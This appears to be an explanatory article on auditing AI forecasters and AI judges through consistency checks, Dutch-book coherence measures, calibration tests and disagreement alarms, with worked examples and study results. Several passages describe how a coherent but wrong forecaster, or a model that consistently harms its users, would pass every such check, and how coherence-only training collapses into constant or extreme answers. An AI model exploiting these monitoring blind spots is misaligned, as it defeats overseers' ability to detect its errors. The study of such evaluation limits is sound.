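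A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. It also fails a three-event version of that check, and a rule that the chance of "A or B" must equal the chance of A plus the chance of B without A, because 0.5 + 0.5 is 1. Of the ten checks, these three correlated most strongly with accuracy on the news questions, at 0.63 to 0.75. That may be a coincidence, and on the forecasting sites' questions the third had a correlation of only 0.20. It still makes sense to prefer checks that a forecaster can't pass by always answering 0.5.

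Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is hard without a consistent model of the world, but such a model can still be wrong. Suppose a forecaster invents a complete future, then gives 100 per cent to everything that happens in it and 0 per cent to everything else. Its answers satisfy all ten rules, because they would be correct if that future came true. If everything turned out the other way, its Brier score would be 1, the worst possible. Adding more rules of probability can't catch this error, because the forecaster's answers would satisfy those too.

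To make it harder for a model to learn to satisfy only a few rules, the researchers suggest choosing the checks at random during training, or having a second model look for checks the forecaster is likely to fail. Neither method would catch false forecasts that are fully consistent with one another.

### Training on outcomes alone

Developers can train a forecaster by rewarding only accuracy, not consistency. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a simple version, in which the reward is minus the squared error of each forecast. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this type of training has improved Brier scores by 5 to 10 per cent, but that after enough training a model may start giving extreme forecasts, close to 0 or 100 per cent. Consistency checks could easily miss that change, because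 extreme forecasts can be consistent with one another.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 questions written from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The news questions were open-ended, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and how well the stated confidence matched the result, but not on consistency. The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, was more accurate than the original and beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on a Brier score adapted to open-ended questions.

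Chandak and colleagues then ran a set of checks that Paleka's team had built from questions about events up to 2028, whose outcomes nobody could yet know. This is how the average violations changed on the arbitrage metric:

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
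| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The main text of the paper reports an overall improvement of 44 per cent, but the ten results in its appendix show an average improvement of 15 per cent. On the frequentist metric, the appendix shows an improvement of only 4 per cent.

Training on outcomes therefore made the model somewhat more consistent overall without rewarding consistency. But an auditor who ran only the negation check would have concluded that the forecaster had become worse. Negation is an obvious first check because it needs only two questions and a simple rule, yet it also gave the misleading result on Paleka's news questions.

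### Training for consistency as well

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, show how the smallest repair can go wrong with forecasts too. In their example, a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first. The smallest change that fixes this sets both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve, but if they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it less accurate.

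The researchers' solution is to train a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast. First, GPT-5.1 searches the web and makes a forecast with a short explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 then writes related questions, and GPT-5.1 forecasts those too. The related questions include the opposite of the original, sets of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and series in which each event implies the next. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads the whole group and revises each forecast.

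Training penalizes the smaller model for three things, weighted roughly equally: its Brier score on questions with known outcomes, the size of its consistency violations, and how far its forecasts move from GPT-5.1's.

A language model screened the related questions, and the researchers then checked 50 approved groups of each type by hand and found none faulty. With samples of that size, up to about 6 per cent of the groups could still be faulty.

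The test used 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. The table compares the trained model with simpler methods and with versions of it trained without one part of the method. All changes are relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements. "Sum violations" are cases where probabilities that should add up to 1 do not, and "order violations" are cases where an event gets a higher probability than another event that it implies.

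| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Order violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for violations | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes all violations | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

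Full training improved both accuracy and consistency. The penalty for violations made the forecasts more consistent, but removing it left accuracy about the same, and the small difference in the table could easily be chance. Most of the gain in accuracy disappeared when the model could no longer read the reasoning.

Both methods in the last two rows removed every violation, but one made the forecasts only slightly more accurate and the other made them worse, which suggests that consistency should not be treated as the goal. The model trained without the penalty roughly halved its sum violations as its forecasts improved. In these tests, as in Chandak's, learning from outcomes reduced violations, but removing violations improved accuracy much less.

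The study also suggests that the negation patch may have hurt GPT-4o mini by mixing its better forecasts with worse ones. A forecaster gets the same Brier score on a question and its opposite if its two probabilities add up to 1. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites, so it was less accurate when asked whether something would not happen. GPT-4o mini may have had the same weakness. After full training, the revised forecasts scored 0.138 and 0.141, so most of the gap had gone.

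Yuan and colleagues measured violations on new questions, but only of the three types they had penalised in training. They did not test the conditional rule, so their results don't show whether the trained model would pass it. That rule was the better guide to accuracy in Paleka's study, and GPT-4o mini failed it more often after the negation patch.

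## Measuring the incoherence of a whole set of forecasts

Each of Paleka's checks applies one rule to a few related questions, but a set of forecasts can satisfy every such rule and still be impossible as a whole. Suppose a model gives each of three bills a 50 per cent chance of passing parliament this year, and each pair of bills a 10 per cent chance of both passing. These figures are possible for any two bills, since the chance of both passing could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent. But they are impossible for all three together, because the chance that at least one bill passes can't be lower than the sum of the three single chances minus the sum of the three pair chances, which is 150 − 30, or 120 per cent.

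A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. To test this, an auditor has to look at all the forecasts together, and the usual method comes from betting.

### Bets that win whatever happens

As in Paleka's arbitrage metric, we can treat each forecast as a price, here for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A bettor may buy or sell any amount at that price. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes a profit in every possible outcome. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

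Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the probabilities all come from one distribution, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that won in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so no such combination exists.

A bettor can always exploit an incoherent set of forecasts. Given the forecasts for the three bills, for example, the bettor sells a bet on each bill for a total of 1.50 and buys a bet on each pair of bills for a total of 0.30. This leaves the bettor with 1.20 before parliament votes.

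| Bills that pass | Bettor owes on single bills | Bettor receives on pairs | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Three | 3 | 3 | 1.20 |

The bettor makes at least 0.20 without knowing anything about parliament.

### The best bets and the nearest coherent forecast

Anyone with a Dutch book can double the profit by doubling the bets, so a useful measure has to limit the total stake. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee when the stakes add up to at most 1.

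To calculate it, the auditor lists every outcome that the questions can tell apart. Three bills have eight. Let pᵢ be the forecast for event i, let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, and let bᵢ be the stake on event i, with a negative number for a sale. The measure is

profit(p) = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The inner part is the worst-case result of a given set of bets, and the outer part maximizes that result over the choice of bets. This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. For the three bills, the best choice is the six bets in the table at a stake of one-sixth each, which guarantees 0.20/6, or about 0.033.

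The same number also measures a distance. It is the smallest amount d such that someone could make the whole set coherent by moving each forecast by no more than d:

profit(p) = min over π of [max over i of |pᵢ − Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ|],

where π is a probability distribution over the outcomes. In the example, lowering each bill to 46.7 per cent and raising each pair to 13.3 per cent is enough. Those figures fit a world in which exactly one bill passes with probability 0.6 and exactly two pass with probability 0.4.

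The largest guaranteed profit from stakes that total 1 equals the distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent set. Suppose a coherent set lies within d of every forecast. Under the distribution behind that set, a stake of size b has an expected profit of at most b × d, so stakes that total 1 have an expected profit of at most d. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so the guaranteed profit is no larger than the distance. The minimax theorem shows that it is also no smaller.

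Like the minimum number of wrong verdicts in the first section, the distance gives an auditor a lower bound on the monitor's error. The true probabilities are coherent, so at least one forecast must differ from its true probability by at least this distance. When the monitor in that section gave each of three agents a 60 per cent chance of having used the one-use key, at least one of those figures was wrong by at least about 27 percentage points.

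Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a model's forecasts of a share's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. The model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1. It assigned 0.8167 to the whole range from −1 to 1. No two of these figures conflict, since each part is less likely than the whole and the parts total less than 1. But the parts add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the whole.

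A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each part and sell a third of a unit on the whole. If the return falls in the range, one purchase pays a third of a unit, which covers what the bettor owes on the sale. If it falls outside, nobody owes anything. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, 0.0334/3, or about 0.011. Raising both parts by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 would make the three forecasts coherent.

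### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. For each of these 100 "stock-days", they gave a model the stock's last 60 daily returns, but not its name, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the researchers asked about each event in a separate session.

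The researchers did most of their work with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its average guaranteed profit was 0.0021, and the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. These profits are small, but rounding can't explain them, because the models answered to four decimal places and rounding at that level can add at most 0.00005. Chance doesn't explain much either, because when the researchers asked every question five times, 95 per cent of the answers were the same each time.

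The other 14 models did worse, some far worse. Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.1994, nearly a hundred times the best model's average, so on a typical stock-day at least one of its 14 forecasts had to move by about 20 percentage points. Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Even so, the rankings by coherence and by Brier score mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed in coherence by more than chance could easily explain, compared with 32 for accuracy.

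The choice of questions probably explains part of this contrast. Nobody can predict much about tomorrow's return on an unnamed stock beyond how often such returns usually occur. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who gave each of the 14 events its usual frequency would expect a Brier score of about 0.205. All fifteen models scored within about 0.011 of that, so none could be much more accurate than another. Accuracy might separate models better on questions where knowledge matters more.

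Outcomes also add noise to accuracy scores. A good forecaster can have an unlucky month on the stock market, but the coherence score doesn't depend on what the market does. Coherence is therefore quicker to measure, but separating 101 pairs by coherence doesn't mean they are also separated by accuracy. The correlation between coherence and accuracy holds only across models as a group, so two models with similar coherence could easily rank in the opposite order on accuracy.

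Data leakage could also have raised the correlation, because some of the models had training data from after the dates in the test. A model that remembered the outcomes would be both accurate and perfectly coherent. The narrow range of Brier scores suggests that there was little leakage.

### Linked questions and irrelevant remarks

The measure depends heavily on which questions the auditor asks. Adding a question can never lower the measure, because a bettor can ignore the new bet. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once, then added the 16 questions about both together, such as whether both would fall by more than one standard deviation. The guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the model's average guaranteed profit on the basic test.

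To separate the effect of adding questions from the effect of linking them, the researchers compared sets of equal size. Each set had four questions about one stock's range and four about combinations with the other stock. In the linked version, the four combinations covered every way for the first stock to land in one range, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the dispersed version, each combination belonged to a different range, so no such sum applied. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher when the researchers linked two days instead of two stocks.

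An auditor looking for errors should therefore choose questions with many logical ties to one another. For the same reason, comparing a profit of 0.002 on one set of questions with a profit of 0.005 on another doesn't show which forecaster is more coherent.

The wording of the request also affected coherence. The researchers tried adding seven short notes from the person asking, such as a remark about having had coffee that morning or about a phone battery being at 70 per cent, and most of them made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The largest increases in incoherence came from a note saying that the person felt optimistic and another saying "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Irrelevant details could raise incoherence tenfold. Useful information could also increase it. Adding a news headline about the company did so considerably, while listing how often past returns had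 fallen in each range reduced incoherence.

GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence nearly disappeared when it received all 14 questions in one request. The model can evidently make its answers consistent when it produces them together, but this doesn't show that its forecasts are any better for users who ask one question at a time. An auditor who gives a forecaster the whole set at once may be testing only its ability to reconcile its answers.

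Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns on a single trading day two, five and ten years ahead, and found average guaranteed profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. Nobody can score the ten-year forecasts for accuracy until 2035.

### What a coherent set proves

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains an advantage of testing with de Finetti's theorem over checking a list of separate rules. Because the theorem holds in both directions, if the linear program returns zero, some probability distribution reproduces every answer the model gave. No further test of the same answers could then show them to be incoherent, so the auditor doesn't need to worry about having forgotten a rule.

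The guarantee covers only the questions asked. The forecasts of 50 per cent for each of the three bills are coherent on their own, and the incoherence appears only after someone asks about the pairs.

It can also be slow to compute. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) compares a bettor who may use any combination of questions with bettors who can bet only on small related groups. The restricted bettors can never guarantee a larger profit, and may guarantee none, as with any two of the bills. Checking every group up to a fixed size remains manageable as the number of questions grows, but checking the whole set is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. The linear program is quick to solve for a given list of outcomes, but each unrelated yes-or-no question doubles the list, and 30 such questions have over a billion possible outcomes. For large sets, auditors will usually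 have to check small groups instead.

Andrews applies the same idea to choices. Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less, and later buys the second when the first would have cost less. No fixed set of preferences explains both purchases. By Afriat's theorem, a shopper's choices fit some consistent set of preferences exactly when they contain no such contradiction, even across a chain of several purchases. A similar theorem covers choices that depend on both preferences and beliefs, such as how to divide money between bets.

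Passing such a test may not mean much if the test is easy. Andrews describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between goods. It scored above 0.997 on an index where 1 means no detected contradiction, which was better than people scored in comparable experiments. But each choice involved only two goods and there were few budgets, so there were few chances to detect a contradiction.

Andrews also warns that a model can pass every test of this type and still have terrible beliefs and goals. The theorems establish that some set of beliefs or preferences would explain the model's behaviour, but they don't limit what those are. A model that consistently acted to harm its users or consistently believed something false would pass.

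### Incoherence and miscalibration

A forecaster can be incoherent on every question and still be perfectly calibrated, so the guaranteed profit does not measure miscalibration. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example in which an event happens half the time. A model answers 0 or 100 per cent when asked whether the event will happen, and is always right, but it always answers 50 per cent when asked whether the event will not happen. Both sets of answers match the actual frequencies exactly, but the two answers on any one occasion add up to either 50 or 150 per cent, so a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.25.

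Average totals are better evidence of miscalibration. In Kato's example the totals average 100 per cent, as they should. If the average total is wrong, the answers to at least one of the questions must be miscalibrated. Kato cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The auditors asked it separately about three mutually exclusive labels, and its probabilities totalled 1.14 on average. The labels' actual frequencies can't total more than 1, so Jev's answers were on average too high by at least 0.14 in total, or about 0.047 per question.

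Kato proves that without further assumptions we can't tell which answer is miscalibrated, because the other answers could always account for the whole error.

Kato turned this reasoning into a statistical test and planned to apply it to four models on two datasets. One of the eight model-dataset combinations didn't qualify after a pilot. The test showed some miscalibration in all seven others, with the minimum average error ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. A result of zero would have meant only that the test had found no miscalibration.

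Improving calibration doesn't necessarily remove incoherence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that models gave lower confidence to a logically easier question 31 per cent of the time. Common methods that reduced calibration error left these violations unchanged.

### A measure for implausible forecasts

The rules of probability allow many beliefs that hardly anyone would accept. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example in *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. An agent puts the chance of Russia invading any European country other than Ukraine at 8 per cent, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7 per cent. These figures are coherent, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, the chance that it invades Austria is 7/8, or about 88 per cent.

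FutureSearch therefore uses soft constraints. It had nine AI agents forecast 1,430 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The agents could search only a frozen copy of the web from before each outcome. A reviewing model then read each agent's forecasts in date order and revised those that didn't fit together. The company measures an agent's inconsistency by how far the reviewer moved its forecasts, in percentage points per question.

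The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least change, 0.96 points per question, and was the most accurate. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. The table shows these results alongside those of the stock-market study.

| | Andrews and Sarkar | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 15 models | 9 agents |
| Constraints | Hard | Soft |
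| Most and least consistent | 0.0021 and 0.1994 guaranteed profit | 0.96 and 2.04 points moved |
| Rank correlation with accuracy | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Pairs separated by consistency | 101 of 105 | 26 of 36 |
| Pairs separated by Brier score | 32 of 105 | 22 of 36 |

The advantage over Brier scores is much smaller in FutureSearch's study, where the agents answered many more questions about many different events. With nine agents, a rank correlation of 0.85 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.97. This interval assumes that the agents are independent, which is doubtful because several use the same model.

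A bigger problem is that the measure depends on the reviewing model's own estimates, for example about Russia, which the linear program doesn't have. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, it will tend to move bad forecasts further than good ones, whether or not they conflict with anything else the agent said. The number of points moved would then predict accuracy even if consistency had nothing to do with it. To test this, the same reviewer could revise each forecast without seeing the others. If those changes predicted accuracy just as well, the original result would reflect the reviewer's knowledge rather than the forecasts' consistency.

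Hard rules still catch a lot of incoherence. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, which searched the web as FutureSearch's agents do, and found that its probabilities for a question and its opposite missed a total of 1 by about 0.22 (root mean square). For sets of three or more alternatives of which exactly one had to happen, the total missed 1 by about 0.47. FutureSearch says it needs the soft rules because leading agents rarely break the hard ones outright, which may be true of its own agents.

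### What repair adds to accuracy

The reviewer's changes made all nine agents more accurate. Their Brier scores improved by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the nine gains were statistically significant. Counting only the forecasts the reviewer changed, the average gain was 0.0048. The less consistent agents tended to gain more.

Suppose a set of forecasts violates hard constraints, and someone replaces it with the nearest coherent set, the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. Dragonevskiy restates a known result that this replacement reduces the set's total squared error by at least that sum in every possible outcome.

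The guarantee applies to the set as a whole, so someone who cares about only one question may get a worse forecast. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, changing 0.40 and 0.50 to 0.45 each made the first forecast, which had been correct, less accurate. But the total squared distance from the true probabilities, 0.40 and 0.30, fell from 0.040 to 0.025 because the second forecast improved by more than the first worsened.

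The guaranteed gain can also be tiny. In the example with the share's return, the repair moves each of three forecasts by 0.011, so the guaranteed improvement in the average Brier score is only about 0.0001. This may partly explain why the smallest repair improved GPT-5.1's accuracy so little.

Soft constraints have no such guarantee, because the truth may be something the reviewer considers implausible. If Russian troops were massing to attack Austria in particular, 8 and 7 per cent could be sensible figures, and the reviewer would be wrong to correct them. FutureSearch's gains are therefore evidence that its reviewer judged these questions well.

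FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the result because it sells forecasts that go through this repair step, which is on by default according to its customer guide, *World Modeling*. But it published the small and insignificant gains along with the large ones. FutureSearch also enters outside tournaments because, as it concedes in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), a team can overfit a benchmark that it uses for development. Its good results in those tournaments are for the complete system, so they don't show how much the repair contributes.

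The customer guide advises people who run the same question several times to turn the repair off, because otherwise the system pulls later answers towards earlier ones. This advice is useful for auditors too, since with the repair on they would be testing whether the system can look up its earlier answers.

### The coherent dogmatist

FutureSearch argues that a consistent set of forecasts is unlikely to be badly wrong. For the set to be badly wrong, each forecast would have to be defensible on its own while all of them erred "in a coordinated direction", which the company says takes effort.

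Andrews and Sarkar describe a dogmatist who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. Like the forecaster in the previous section that invents a complete future, the dogmatist is coherent whatever the auditor asks, so the guaranteed profit is always zero.

FutureSearch could reply that such forecasts are not defensible on their own, and it does limit its claim to agents whose individual forecasts are reasonable. That answers the extreme case, since a forecast that every stock will rise 150 per cent is easy to reject, but a mistaken view of the economy in 2035 is much harder to reject. Deciding which forecasts are reasonable requires knowledge of the world, and auditors use consistency checks because they lack that knowledge.

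A less extreme dogmatist doesn't need to coordinate anything, because one false assumption can affect every forecast that depends on it. FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, describes a case in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*. After the US government restricted access to Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, he used his company's system to forecast how the dispute would end. He combined 33 smaller forecasts covering several scenarios. Nearly all of them assumed that Americans would regain access before foreigners did, but everyone regained it at once.

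Schwarz thinks his forecasts shared a mistake in reasoning, though he accepts that he may have been unlucky, and one case can't settle which. Each forecast was presumably defensible on its own, and nobody tried to get them all wrong in the same way. A repair step could make this problem worse. FutureSearch's system looks for the assumptions behind related questions and uses one view of each assumption throughout. If that view is wrong, the repair may remove disagreements between forecasts that could have revealed the mistake.

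Training for coherence alone can also make a model confident without making it accurate. Dragonevskiy trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on facts with known answers and penalized it whenever a bettor could have made a guaranteed profit by betting against its probabilities. The bets covered a statement and its negation, and the same statement in two formats. On new statements, the median profit from negation was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained without the penalty. But in two of the four training runs, accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of failure. In one, the model answered 50 per cent to everything. In the other, it gave extreme answers that were consistent with one another but unrelated to the truth.

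A second experiment also penalized inaccurate probabilities on the tested statements whose truth was known. This time eight of ten runs met the standard for keeping their accuracy, and one of the other two only just missed it. The penalty for incoherence was weaker in these runs, but four more runs with that penalty at its original strength also avoided the collapse on average.

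## Disagreement alarms for AI judges

When AI judges disagree about the same work, they can't all be right. Corrada-Emmanuel used this to build what he calls a no-knowledge alarm, which can prove that at least one judge is less accurate than required, even when nobody knows any of the right answers.

### How the alarm works

The auditor first sets a requirement, for example that every judge must be more than 50% accurate on each label. A judge's accuracy on a label is the share of cases with that correct label that the judge labels correctly.

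The auditor doesn't know the answer key, but can list every possible count of each label in it. With ten cases and two labels, a and b, the key could contain anywhere from zero to ten a's, so there are 11 possible counts. For each count, the auditor works out the highest accuracy each judge could have had. The alarm goes off only when no count would let all the judges meet the accuracy requirement, which means at least one judge has failed, whatever the right answers are.

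The best possible accuracy follows from a simple rule. Suppose a judge gave label L to R cases, and Q cases truly deserve it. The judge can't have been right about more than R of them, because it used the label only R times. Its accuracy on L is therefore at most

min(1, R/Q).

A judge can reach this limit on every label at once, because any leftover verdicts can go to cases whose correct label is different.

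*Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers*, part of the documentation for Corrada-Emmanuel's NTQR software, gives an example in which two judges label ten cases a or b. One judge gave 2 a's and 8 b's, and the other gave 8 a's and 2 b's. If the answer key has five of each, the first judge can be right on at most 2/5 of the a's, and the second on at most 2/5 of the b's. A key with fewer a's would raise the first judge's maximum but lower the second's. None of the 11 possible numbers of a's in the key lets both judges exceed 50 per cent on both labels, so the alarm sounds.

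There is a shortcut for finding the level at which an alarm will sound. Let m be the smallest number of times that any judge used a given label. If every judge is to have an accuracy of at least x on that label, the key can't contain more than m/x cases of it. Adding this up over all the labels gives

x ≤ (sum of the m's) / (number of cases).

In the example, the limit is (2 + 2)/10, or 40 per cent. In practice it can be slightly lower, because a key contains whole numbers of cases.

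The alarm always needs at least two judges. The key might have the same totals as a single judge's verdicts, in which case that judge could be perfect. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) explains in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* that totals reveal very little about one judge. Given the key's totals, the judge's totals fix the difference between the number of correct a's and the number of correct b's, but not the sum. Suppose a judge answers a in 60 of 100 cases, and 50 of the 100 are truly a. The judge must have 10 more correct a's than correct b's. That could mean 50 and 40, for an accuracy of 90 per cent, or 10 and 0, for 10 per cent.

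Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, compare the alarm to a smoke detector, which can show that something is wrong but not what caused it or how to fix it.

### Twenty-five comparisons

Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrated the alarm on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges read two chatbots' answers to the same question and decide whether model a was better, model b was better, or they tied. He used 25 comparisons graded by two judges, GPT-4 and the majority view of the benchmark's creators. At least two other human experts had also voted on each comparison, which gave him an answer key to check the result against.

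The first judge gave 5 a's, 10 b's and 10 ties. The second gave 4 a's, 18 b's and 3 ties. (The paper is inconsistent about which judge was which, but this doesn't affect the calculation.) Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these totals set off the alarm at a requirement of 50 per cent, because no possible answer key lets both judges exceed 50 per cent accuracy on every label. A companion paper on the same comparisons reports that any requirement above 46 per cent sets off the alarm.

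A calculation by hand gives a different answer. Suppose the key contains 6 a's, 15 b's and 4 ties:

| Label | Cases in the key | First judge's best result | Second judge's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| b | 15 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Tie | 4 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Both judges could have been right on at least two thirds of the items with each label, so an alarm at 50 per cent would be a false alarm in the logical sense, because it would signal a proof that doesn't exist.

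Two thirds is also the highest accuracy that both judges could reach on every label under any key. For both to exceed it, the key could contain at most 5 a's, because the second judge gave only 4, at most 14 b's, because the first judge gave only 10, and at most 4 ties, because the second judge gave only 3. Such a key would cover at most 23 of the 25 cases. The alarm should therefore sound only when the required accuracy is above 66.7 per cent.

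One might object that the totals leave out information, and that the two judges' verdicts on each comparison could rule this key out. The paper gives the number of comparisons for each pair of verdicts, and they fit the key exactly:

| First judge | Second judge | Comparisons | Right answer under this key |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 3 | a |
| a | b | 2 | a |
| Tie | a | 1 | a |
| b | b | 10 | b |
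| Tie | b | 6 | b in five, tie in one |
| Tie | tie | 3 | tie |

If these are the correct answers, the first judge is right on 5 of the 6 a's, 10 of the 15 b's and all 4 ties, and the second judge also reaches every limit in the earlier table. No valid alarm could sound at 50 per cent, however much detail about the verdicts it used.

The key also passes the test in Corrada-Emmanuel's software, NTQR. To meet a 50 per cent requirement there, twice a judge's number of correct verdicts on each label must exceed the number of cases with that label. Twenty-five comparisons with three labels have 351 possible label counts, and both judges can meet this requirement on 25 of them. The two counts the paper works through, one with 25 a's and one with 8 a's, 9 b's and 8 ties, fail, but the alarm requires all 351 to fail. Neither paper appears to have been corrected.

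The reported threshold is wrong, but the method still gives a valid alarm when applied correctly. Corrada-Emmanuel's conclusion about these judges is also still true. According to the human experts, the right answers were 4 a's, 14 b's and 7 ties. The first judge was right on only 25 per cent of the a's and the second on only 14 per cent of the ties, so both failed the requirement, although nobody could have proved that from their verdicts alone.

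The auditor would have needed only a little outside knowledge. If at least 6 of the comparisons were known to be ties, the second judge, which called only 3 ties, could not have been right on more than half of the ties. NTQR lets the user add such knowledge by restricting the range of keys it searches.

The auditor could also set a requirement for overall accuracy instead of accuracy on each label. The two judges disagreed on 9 of the 25 comparisons, and at most one of them can have been right each time. Together they therefore gave at most 41 correct verdicts out of 50, so at least one judge was right on no more than 20 of the 25. An alarm would be valid for any requirement above 80 per cent. The judges' actual scores were 56 and 60 per cent, so both were much less accurate than even this alarm could show.

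All of this assumes that each comparison has a right answer. Human experts agreed with one another on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, and for some pairs of answers there may be no fact about which is better.

### Three graders of arithmetic

The alarm works much better on another set of verdicts. In NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, Gemini Pro, a Mistral model and GPT-4-Turbo judged whether each of 281 arithmetic solutions written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, contained a mistake. Mistakes appeared in 237 of them.

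| Grader | Times it reported a mistake | Mistakes caught (of 237) | Correct solutions accepted (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 27 | 21 (9%) | 38 (86%) |
| Mistral | 27 | 26 (11%) | 43 (98%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 234 | 211 (89%) | 21 (48%) |

An auditor without the answers would see only the first column of figures. The smallest number of "mistake" verdicts is 27, and the smallest number of "correct" verdicts is GPT-4-Turbo's 47. The shortcut gives (27 + 47)/281, or about 26 per cent, so the alarm sounds at any requirement higher than that. This proves that at least one grader is very poor on at least one label. In fact, all three graders were below 50 per cent on one label.

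The alarm would not have gone off without GPT-4-Turbo. Gemini Pro and Mistral each missed about nine in ten mistakes, but both reported 27 mistakes, which is what two perfect judges would report if the answer key contained 27.

Comparing the graders' verdicts one solution at a time helps only a little. Both graders reported a mistake in the same 2 solutions, and each reported mistakes in 25 others that the other grader accepted. If those 2 solutions were the only ones with real mistakes, both graders would have caught every mistake and accepted 91 per cent of the correct solutions. No other answer key gives both graders a better score, so the item-by-item alarm would sound only if the required accuracy were above 91 per cent.

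Comparing verdicts item by item is more useful when judges have the same totals but contradict each other. Corrada-Emmanuel gives the case of two judges that each return 10 a's and 10 ties over 20 comparisons but never agree. At most one of them can be right about each comparison, so they have at most 20 correct verdicts between them. For both to be right more than half the time on every label, each would need more than 10 correct verdicts. An alarm at 50 per cent is therefore valid, although the totals alone would never trigger it.

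For the arithmetic graders, a rough estimate of how many solutions were wrong would have been more useful than a closer look at the verdicts. Hand-checking a few dozen of the 281 solutions, chosen at random, would have shown that well over 100 contained mistakes. A grader that reported only 27 mistaken solutions can't have caught more than 27 per cent of them. Comparing the graders' counts with that estimate identifies Gemini Pro and Mistral as failing, which the alarm alone can't do.

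### Estimating error rates from agreement

An alarm gives a yes or no, but auditors usually want to know how often each judge is wrong. Statisticians can estimate this without an answer key, but they have to make assumptions about how the judges' errors are related.

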